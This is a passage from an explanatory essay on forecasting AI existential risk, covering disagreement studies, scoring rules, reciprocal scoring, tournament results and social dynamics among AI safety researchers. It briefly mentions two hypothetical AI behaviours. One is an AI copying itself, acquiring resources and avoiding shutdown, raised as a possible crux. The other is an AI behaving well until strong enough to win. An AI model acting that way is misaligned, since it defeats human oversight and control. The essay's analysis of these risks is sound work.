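The institute ran a smaller, narrower follow-up in 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, tried to find out why they disagreed. The event they considered was an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

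The worried group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The participants also looked for cruxes, here meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two sides closer together. For each candidate, they estimated how likely the event was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened and if it didn't. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

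Even a good question may resolve little of a disagreement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a worried forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the testers will find these abilities, and would raise their estimate of the risk from 20 per cent to 30 if they did and lower it to 10 if they didn't. A sceptic puts the chance of the finding at 20 per cent, and would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.12 per cent to 0.4 or lower it to 0.05. If the testers find these abilities, the sceptic's estimate more than triples, but the gap between the two estimates grows from about 20 percentage points to nearly 30. If they don't, the gap shrinks to about 10. In the actual study, the participants' answers implied that the best question would close only about a twentieth of the gap on average.

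Both groups expected powerful AI, giving a probability of about 90 per cent that it would outdo people at nearly all economically important tasks by 2100. The forecaster mentioned earlier, by contrast, came away from a tournament debate thinking that the main dispute was whether AI would transform the world this century. The sceptics in the 2023 project expected the transformation but thought people would keep control of it for a long time, or that AI systems would have neither the means nor a reason to wipe everyone out so soon.

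The two groups' answers were much closer when they were asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with a median of 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 for the sceptics. The wider definition accounts for some of the change, so these figures don't show that the dispute is only about timing. But a sceptic who gives 0.12 per cent for this century and 30 per cent for the next thousand years does not think AI is safe, and expects the danger to arrive slowly enough for several generations to work on it. Most of the worried group feared that people alive today would have to solve the problem.

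## Whether the estimates can be tested

Months of debate did little to bring worried forecasters and sceptics together, but events may still show who is right. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, doubts that predictions of extinction can be tested this way. In September 2026, she said in a CNN report, carried by Scripps News, that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". The report cited Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within ten years. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false.

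### What survival would show

No single outcome can strictly falsify a probability between 0 and 1. A dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain, and humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute Hubinger's estimate. An outcome can still favour one forecaster over another, because by Bayes' theorem it shifts the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it.

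If humanity survives to 2036, that will do little to show whether a forecaster who put the chance of extinction by then at 10 per cent was more accurate than one who put it at 1 per cent. The first gave survival a probability of 90 per cent and the second 99 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should lower the chance that the first is right only from 50 per cent to 47.6 per cent. If the first forecaster had instead put extinction at 99 per cent, that chance would fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

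| Forecast of extinction by the deadline | Chance that this forecaster is right, rather than one who said 1%, if everyone survives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 33.6% |
| 95% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 1.0% |

Survival past the stated date can therefore all but refute a high estimate, but it barely counts against a moderate one. If the first two forecasters repeated their estimates of 10 and 1 per cent every decade, humanity would have to survive for more than 300 years before the evidence favoured the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

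Survival can't count against a forecast that has no deadline, such as Dario Amodei's 25 per cent. A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition comes true. The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, can't fail while nobody builds superhuman AI. But if somebody built it with present methods and people were still alive long afterwards, the claim would be about as thoroughly refuted as a forecast can be. Yudkowsky and Soares have therefore taken a bigger risk of being proved wrong than people who say 10 per cent.

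Khlaaf's objection also applies to confident sceptics. Only extinction could count heavily against an estimate of one in a million, and nobody would be left to observe it. Survival would favour that estimate over one of 10 per cent, but only by 10 to 9, and it would favour an estimate of 1 per cent over the 10 per cent one by almost as much.

She may have been objecting to the lack of an account of how extinction would happen as much as to the number. The CNN report compared predictions of extinction with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can examine that promise by asking whether his company SpaceX has a vehicle or a lander that could do it. Nate Soares told CNN that the details of an AI attack are beside the point, because a sufficiently capable AI would find methods that people can't imagine. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie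 Mellon University who has a doctorate in microbiology, called this kind of argument "handwaving". He said that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

Soares has a point, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without predicting any of the moves. But the beginner's confidence is based on many recorded games between strong and weak players. Soares's forecast could still be right without specifying a method of attack, but outsiders have fewer steps to check before the predicted extinction.

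### Calibration and scoring rules

Weather forecasters also give probabilities that no single day can refute, so people test them over many days. Philip Tetlock tested political experts in the same way, after finding their predictions too vague to check. According to the *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford, Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" for a prediction that everyone will die.

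The simplest test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of rain on each of 50 days, and it rains on 10 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at 20 per cent. If it rains on 25, the forecasts were too low. Calibration isn't enough, though. In a town where it rains one day in five, somebody who says 20 per cent every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

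Scoring rules also measure how well a forecaster distinguishes wet days from dry ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 per cent forecast of rain scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better.

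Statisticians call both rules proper, because forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely and reports that figure expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 per cent would worsen the expected score to 0.25.

If humanity survives to the deadline, a forecaster who put extinction at 10 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.01, and one who said 1 per cent gets 0.0001, a gap of about 0.01. Two people who gave an election winner 45 and 46 per cent chances would differ by about as much, which is too little to show from one election that the second was a better judge.

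Even a long series of questions may not show who forecasts well. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulated tournaments between contestants of known skill and found that 100 questions were too few to reliably tell the better forecasters from the worse. Luck mattered more than skill, and a contestant with biased forecasts could win because the outcomes happened to lean the same way.

### F and G

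Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that rare events make the problem far worse. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a different set of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F reports the true probabilities. G does too, but never goes below 1 per cent, so G gives 1 per cent to an event with a true chance of one in a million.

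Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters, defined so that one of them, F, is better. For F to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that no one can detect from a forecaster's record that the forecaster systematically overestimates very small risks.

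The calculation compares F's advantage with the effect of luck. G's minimum of 0.01 makes a difference only for events whose true probability is lower than that, which are one in a hundred. On those events F's logarithmic score is better by something on the order of 0.01, so the average advantage over all events is on the order of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. With the Brier score it is about 0.000001. Luck typically moves a single score by about 0.3. Averaging over N events divides the effect of luck by the square root of N, so N has to be enormous before that effect is smaller than F's advantage.

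Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are orders of magnitude. If anything, they understate their result, because including the constants they omit gives about two billion events for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score.

But the result depends on F and G predicting different events. One may then score worse because its events were harder to predict, and it takes a great many events to average that out. If F and G predict the same events, they get identical scores on every event with a true probability of 1 per cent or more, so only the rarer events affect the comparison.

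Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, so these figures are not theirs. If both forecasters predict the same events, F needs about 1,100 events with true probabilities below 1 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of the better logarithmic score. G gives each event a 1 per cent probability and so expects 11 to happen, but the true probabilities average half a per cent, so only about five do. If G's probabilities were right, the chance of five or fewer would be only about 4 per cent.

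The figure of 1,100 comes from the normal approximation, which gives a number a little too low when so few events happen. An exact calculation gives nearly 1,400. With the Brier score, the number is about 800 to 1,000. If nobody selected the questions for rarity and the probabilities were spread evenly, as in the original example, F and G would have to answer about 110,000 questions to include 1,100 rare ones. That is a lot of questions, but about a thousandth of a hundred million.

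Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1 per cent were right, the chance of that would be only one in 20. Overestimates of rare events can therefore be detected if forecasters answer enough of the same questions about such events.

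Pessimists about testing are right when the probabilities are extremely small. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes Tetlock and Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, as saying that nobody had worked out how to run a tournament for probabilities between 1 per cent and one in ten billion. They doubted that anyone would live long enough to finish one. By the same arithmetic, showing that one in ten billion is too high would take about 30 billion events. But most arguments over p(doom) concern probabilities much closer to 1 per cent, where a few hundred or a few thousand events would be enough.

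Forecasters do not have a thousand resolved forecasts that are comparable to extinction. They could easily find a thousand rare events of other kinds, such as bank failures and severe earthquakes, and see who says 1 per cent when the true probability is one in ten thousand. That would expose people who exaggerate all small risks, but it would not show whether someone who is accurate about banks is also accurate about AI. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, an excellent record on elections is no reason to believe a forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. This is again the problem of the missing reference class, and it would remain even if extinction were much less rare.

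### The penalty for answering too low

Scoring rules penalise overestimates and underestimates of a rare event very differently. On the logarithmic score, someone who said 1 per cent loses 0.01 points if the event doesn't happen and 4.6 if it does. If it happens, someone who said one in a million loses 13.8 points, and someone who said 0 loses infinitely many, which no other forecasts can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor say this severity is one reason the forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

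They think it also inflates estimates of extinction. The risk has so many unknowns that a forecaster has a range in mind, not a precise figure, and they argue that the rational choice is to report the higher end. They clarify in a footnote that reporting the mean of the range gives the best score on average, whereas what people ordinarily think of as their true belief may be closer to the median.

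The median and the mean can differ greatly. If someone finds five values for a risk equally plausible (0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent), the median is 0.1 per cent and the mean is 2.2 per cent. Given those beliefs, reporting 2.2 per cent gives the best expected score. Reporting the top value, 10 per cent, would worsen the expected score by almost exactly as much as reporting the median.

A scoring rule gives this person a reason to say 2.2 per cent, but not to exaggerate. The mean is also the right answer if the question is how likely the event is, as the dispute over Bates's survey showed. The footnote helps explain why people who think the risk is "probably tiny" can honestly give a number above 1 per cent, but it doesn't show that the number is too high.

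Scoring would instead encourage low estimates for extinction itself. A forecasting website could award points on the question only if people survived, so a forecaster who cared only about points should answer 0. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may ignore these incentives when a question won't resolve for decades.

### Asking forecasters to predict one another

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers, a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had developed in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can check. Under this method, the organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two separate groups, and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median.

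Rewarding forecasters for matching one another's answers seems at first to encourage agreement whether or not they are right. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize if all three answers match. If they all give the same answer, whichever it is, none of them gains by changing it alone.

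Now suppose Anna always does the serious work, Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three does, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too, so all three say 500 million. The method therefore depends on some participants being conscientious and on careful people reaching similar answers.

Karger and colleagues discuss several ways that reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts, could go wrong. Forecasters might copy a bias they think the others have, do as little work as possible, or arrange answers with a friend in the other group. They might also leave out information the others don't have. On this last problem, Karger and colleagues reply that if each person in a group of 50 has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the same information, the chance that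 all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent.

An experiment in June 2021 tested whether people forecast accurately when rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters. In it, 1,284 members of the public forecast oil prices, the weather, Covid cases and similar matters for the end of that month. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes for accuracy, measured by the Brier score. Another competed to match the panel, and a third knew that their accuracy would not affect their reward. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the unscored group. On a stricter measure that also accounted for people's confidence, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

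This is good evidence that people who have to match skilled forecasters put in real effort. But the questions resolved in less than four weeks, and everyone could look up the same figures. The superforecasters were also competing for accuracy prizes, so the matching group was trying to match people whose answers would soon be checked against the facts, and estimates of extinction have no similar check.

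Forecasts of extinction also seem to violate the condition that careful people arrive at similar answers. The superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament worked for months, but the experts' median estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. A superforecaster who predicts medians of 0.4 per cent for the other superforecasters and 3 per cent for the AI experts could win both prizes without learning anything about which group is right.

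Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about AI extinction, because there is so little evidence to find. They also point out that the tournament's medians, 0.38 and 3 per cent, are now public, so participants in a future round could start from them and adjust slightly. The estimates might then converge because people had read the same report, which could easily be mistaken for growing agreement about the risk.

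Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make a more modest case for the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They recommend using it to supplement ordinary accuracy scores and to judge which questions would be most informative and which explanations most insightful. They argue that it would be worth having even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead.

### The tournament's first results

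By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, which allowed a less direct test. If the most accurate forecasters on these questions had consistently given high estimates of extinction, or consistently low ones, that would be some reason to trust their side. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of any of the long-term risks.

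Superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, so the scores measured some kind of skill. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. Both rules do well on unlikely events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were about these. The no-change rule would also put the risk of extinction at zero, and it would look accurate every year until an extinction happened.

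Thirty-eight questions are also far fewer than the 100 that proved too few in the simulated tournaments. When luck strongly affects scores, a real link between forecasting skill and p(doom) would show up as a weak correlation or none. So the result supports neither side, but it doesn't prove that skill is unrelated to p(doom).

The questions about AI produced a clearer result. Participants gave these probabilities to what AI systems went on to achieve:

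| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but only if the four results were independent. The same improvement in language models lies behind all of them, so together they may not be much stronger evidence than a single result.

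The experts' advantage also disappeared in other fields. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' forecasts about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air were also less accurate than the superforecasters'. One explanation is that people who specialise in a technology expect it to advance quickly, which helped the AI specialists because AI did advance quickly.

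### How reliably people underestimate AI

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same error in a survey of its regular panel, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

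Some forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares predictions for several AI tests with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was the only one for which forecasts were too low by as much as 20 points. All the forecasts mentioned here were too low, but most of the errors were small.

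Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, regards AI as an exception to what forecasters have learned in other fields. He writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. He adds that some experts don't think this record needs explaining. A single miss of this kind proves little, since events given a 5 per cent chance should happen about one time in 20, but a long run of misses in the same direction is hard to attribute to chance.

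These results are evidence about one part of p(doom), the probability that powerful AI arrives soon. People who have underestimated progress should probably raise that probability, and with it their p(doom) for the next decade or two. The results are much weaker evidence about whether people could control such an AI. A forecaster might have predicted every score and still expect the systems to remain obedient.

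Speed may affect the danger as well, because faster progress leaves governments and researchers less time to prepare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert said 2 per cent if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it is rapid. An expert with those beliefs who learned in 2030 that progress had been rapid would have good reason to move to 10 per cent. That figure would still be an untested judgement, because events would have shown only how fast AI had progressed.

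More results will come in 2030. One of the tournament's questions is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. If he does, the odds favouring the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' rise ninefold. If he doesn't, those odds are multiplied by 0.91/0.99, a fall of about 8 per cent, which is about as much as they would fall if humanity survived in the extinction question. Unlike with extinction, people will be around to record either outcome, and organisers can ask many such questions.

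*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments about AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can be calibrated on AGI directly. It proposes keeping separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It acknowledges that it is still unknown how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to distant ones.

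### Smaller losses

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) tries to connect the distant catastrophe to observable events. It is a dashboard of AI models' forecasts of harms of various sizes, updated weekly. Each model searches the web and gives a probability with a short explanation. The launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), describes taking the median of four leading models' forecasts, including those of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.

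In September 2026 the models' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47 per cent by the end of 2030, 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100. Individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. A few months earlier, the institute's human experts had answered a similar question with 2 per cent for 2050 and 5 per cent for 2100.

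The models also forecast the combined harm from cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and misaligned AI, using much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford thinks one advantage of the project is that people can observe such losses, which "might well tell us something about larger risks". If AI causes far less damage by 2030 than the models predicted, that would be a reason to distrust their 6 per cent estimate.

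Success at forecasting small disasters would be a stronger reason to trust forecasts of extinction if both had the same causes, as they do with asteroids, but that is doubtful for AI. In the institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Someone could forecast power cuts and bank fraud well and know nothing about whether an AI will try to take over. Superforecasters gave the higher number in this survey, but in the 2022 tournament they thought extinction much less likely than the AI experts did, so a higher forecast for smaller harms need not come with a higher forecast for extinction.

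The models' forecasting record is recent. The institute says that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had earlier pointed out that the questions resolved so far were mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Even so, success on questions about the next few weeks or months is weak support for a forecast about 2050.

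Models may also handle conditional questions poorly, which matters for p(doom) because so many estimates assume that AGI arrives. According to Alexander, the institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilizations. They can reload the same position many times, change one thing, and count how often each result follows. This gives them a frequency to test forecasts against, which they can't get for one-off events in the real world, though nobody knows how well skill at forecasting Freeciv carries over to real events.

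Of the losses the dashboard tracks, those from misaligned AI are closest to the danger that most people with a high p(doom) have in mind. A steady rise in them would worry many sceptics. Their absence would reassure people who expect failures of control to grow gradually much more than people who think a capable AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, because the second group also expects early losses to be small.

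## What exchanging numbers does within AI safety circles

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a few elections would expose a group of forecasters who always favoured the incumbent, but there is no similar check on estimates of extinction risk. If the people who make these estimates influence one another, or held unusual views before they met, the resulting error could last for decades. Critics have suggested several ways this might happen among AI safety researchers and the forecasters and effective altruists who mix with them. There is good evidence for some of these effects, but only anecdotes for others.

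### A high number as a badge

Kevin Roose's 2023 article about p(doom) included the idea that people quote a number to show they take AI risk seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that within AI safety a high number has become "a way to signal one's identity and commitment to the cause". In a group that admires concern about AI, a high number wins approval and carries little risk, since nobody can prove it wrong. Someone who privately believes 15 per cent might say 25, or keep quiet while a colleague who believes 60 speaks up.

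*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread on X in which Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint. He wrote that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up "AI timelines" (guesses at when AGI would arrive) at parties. Just as they seemed to have listened, he said, they began trading p(doom) instead. He thinks it fills the same psychological role, and he compared it to an astrological sign. Yudkowsky is more worried about AI than almost anyone else who fears it, so he probably didn't mean to belittle that fear.

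A commenter on the thread dislikes how often people with a high p(doom) say that people with a low one should be ignored, and vice versa. The commenter calls this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. A group that stops listening to its dissenters also becomes more uniform, even if nobody in it changes their mind.

Some defenders of p(doom) judge people by the number they give. *In partial defence of p(doom)* expresses the suspicion that an AI developer who answers below 1 per cent is either uninformed or "maybe dumb in some ways". Liron Shapira has described some low answers as outside the "galaxy of saneness". Such judgements give a speaker who wants to be taken seriously a reason to adjust their number.

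Whether many speakers do this is conjecture. A researcher could test it by asking the same people for their p(doom) twice, once anonymously and once in front of colleagues, but none of the surveys and tournaments described earlier made that comparison. Signalling is also an unlikely explanation for the AI Impacts results, since a researcher who fills in a questionnaire alone is not answering in front of colleagues.

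People can sincerely believe a p(doom) that they also use to signal membership in a group. Nate Soares says he has stopped saving for retirement, which would cost him a lot if he only wanted to impress others. This suggests that he would give the same number in private, though it doesn't make his estimate right.

### Who joins

Tim Tyler pointed out in 2010 that an organisation set up to prevent doom attracts people who already think it likely. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 computer science students put p(doom) above 50 per cent, and that a fifth of those 500 go into AI safety, along with 1 per cent of the other students. Just over half of the field (100 people out of 195) would then put p(doom) above 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of the students.

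Narayanan and Kapoor think selection bias affects AI researchers in general, because many enter the field believing that AI can change the world. People who believe this can reasonably fear that the change will be for the worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a high p(doom) makes people more likely to take up forecasting, a hobby whose community overlaps heavily with effective altruism.

The best evidence for selection comes from the Harvard event on AI risk, where the audience was already far more worried than AI researchers before anyone had spoken. Severin Field found a similar gap between safety researchers and others in machine learning, but he surveyed the safety researchers after they had joined the field, so his results can't separate selection from the effect of what they learned on the job.

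The evidence for a selection effect among forecasters is weaker. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction much less likely than the AI experts did. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection may still have raised the superforecasters' estimate, but they don't measure the effect.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in *First Monday*, examines how the field recruits and keeps its members. It treats effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It analyses four of the community's activities: building a community through web forums and careers advice, forecasting AI, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions.

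Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the online forums and chooses a career in AI because of what she finds there. While working at a technology company, she realises that the same community increasingly shapes how journalists and policymakers think. A student who found the arguments unconvincing could have dropped out at any stage, so it is hard to tell how much the community changed people's views and how much it retained people who already agreed.

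The Future Fund's contest combined several of these activities. Alex Bates entered it with his survey of people already interested in AI risk. The fund's money came from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who had committed it to effective altruist and longtermist causes.

A study of this kind can show that the same people, ideas and money turn up in all four activities, but not how much they raise anyone's p(doom). The podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarises Ahmed as saying that the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". That is a stronger claim, because it suggests that the urgency comes mainly from the community. Rapid progress in AI is an obvious alternative explanation, and evidence about recruitment practices alone can't show which is right.

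Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how small the AI safety world is. Since January 2024 one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on the arrival of powerful AI. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism comes from inside the circle. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have close friends and partners among their colleagues or at the AI companies. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than a stranger. Hiring acquaintances tends to bring in people with similar opinions.

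All this makes agreement among a hundred safety researchers much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same conclusion separately. It doesn't show that the field is wrong. People who study earthquakes probably worry about them more than other people do, partly because worried people chose the subject and partly because researchers know more about it.

Selection and social pressure can also push estimates down. People who think AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason not to help build it, so the staff who remain at AI companies may be less worried than the evidence warrants. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a "much, much lower bar" at the company than discussion of the downsides. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find these less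 persuasive and leave them out of their essay. The net effect of these opposing pressures on the estimates is unknown.

These initial differences seem to last. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen observed that people in this debate often change their minds about small things but rarely about large ones, unless their friends think differently. Nielsen, who takes the danger from AI seriously himself, doesn't blame them. He thinks the arguments on both sides are too weak to force anyone to change their mind, so people tend to go along with those around them. Physicists, by contrast, quickly agreed that moving clocks run slow, because the evidence forced them to.

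### Counting one opinion twice

When people adjust their numbers towards those of their friends, one person's opinion can count several times. Suppose Ann believes doom is 80 per cent likely, while Ben and Cal have each independently arrived at 10 per cent. Ben and Cal both respect Ann, so each averages her number with his own and announces 45 per cent. Ann's opinion now contributes to all three numbers.

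| | Independent view | Announced number |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 80% |
| Ben | 10% | 45% |
| Cal | 10% | 45% |
| Average | 33% | 57% |

A reader who averages the three announcements gets 57 per cent, though the independent views average only 33. Ann's opinion has two thirds of the weight in the reader's average, because it counts fully in her own answer and for half of each of the others. The error can also spread to people who see the published average. Suppose Dee would have said 10 per cent on her own, but moves halfway to the published 57 and announces about 33. The four announcements then average 51 per cent, while the four independent views average 27.5.

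Ben and Cal acted reasonably. If Ann knows more than they do, moving towards her number probably makes each of theirs more accurate. The reader is mistaken to treat the three announcements as separate pieces of evidence. There would be no error if all three had listened to one another equally, since each would have announced 33 per cent.

Double counting favours whoever gets the most attention, who need not be a pessimist. If Ann and Cal had both deferred to Ben, the announcements would have averaged 22 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given two numbers, is a real example of someone lowering his estimate in response to others. Anyone who averages his lower figure with those of the colleagues who persuaded him counts their doubts twice.

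The rationalist community has a theoretical reason for moving towards other people's numbers. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same prior probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. People who swap p(doom) figures are not perfectly rational and rarely share priors, so the theorem doesn't imply that they should settle on a number between their own. *In partial defence of p(doom)* treats such attempts at agreement as misguided and lists them among the term's bad effects, along with cascades of people copying one another.

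He adds that these things would happen even if nobody stated a probability. He is probably right, because a newcomer can pick up a group's mood without hearing a number. Stating numbers even makes the problem easier to correct. If Ben says 45 per cent and mentions that he gave Ann's 80 per cent half the weight, a listener can work out that Ben's own estimate was 10 per cent. The listener couldn't do that if Ben said only that he had become "quite worried" since talking to Ann.

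Another possible remedy is to ask everyone for their independent view and ignore the adjusted one, but this can throw away useful information. A forecaster from the 2022 tournament objected that when he steps back from his own arguments, he averages other people's opinions but also considers past cases, such as the meeting of humans and Neanderthals, or early governments' attempts to train an army that would not stage a coup. He thinks some of what he has learned from these cases is missing from other people's estimates.

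The LessWrong critic who called p(doom) a "dumb meme" would rather hear how someone's view has changed. He imagines a gloomy man who has always put the odds of extinction at 99 to 1, purely because of his temperament. The man then learns of a promising alignment technique and lowers the odds to 9 to 1. His p(doom) of 90 per cent sounds terrible, even though the good news cut his odds by a factor of 11. A listener who adopts the 90 per cent figure is influenced by the man's temperament as well as his evidence.

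This is better to exchange, but people can also double-count it. If two friends have both read about the technique and each reports a factor of 11, a listener who multiplies the factors will cut the odds by a factor of 121 because of one discovery. The listener still has to ask where each friend's evidence came from.

No one knows how much double counting affects the p(doom) figures in circulation. The arithmetic behind it is sound, and some people, such as Hinton, do adjust their numbers in light of others' views. But in the 2022 tournament, forecasters saw one another's estimates for months and neither group moved far, so copying may be less common than critics fear, at least among people who have already considered the arguments.

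### Forecasts about one's own choices

Nielsen objects that a "probability of doom" treats the future as something that will happen to people regardless of what they do. Some choices would make disaster almost inevitable and others would make it extremely unlikely, so he wants people to work out which are which. He became frustrated with the term when he kept hearing staff at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions made no difference. He calls it a "conceptual hazard", meaning an idea that can lead people into error merely because they use it.

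The "dumb meme" critic thinks that a forecast can help cause what it predicts. He gives the example of telling his wife that there is an 8 per cent chance they will divorce within five years. She might take this as a sign that he isn't committed and reply with 14 per cent, which would make him less committed too. Similarly, if the head of an AI company says that its rivals will never slow down, they may reasonably conclude that this company doesn't intend to slow down either.

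He has also met people whose p(doom) is low because they think racing ahead would be so dangerous that humanity will surely stop. Someone who hears only the low number would assume they think racing ahead is safe.

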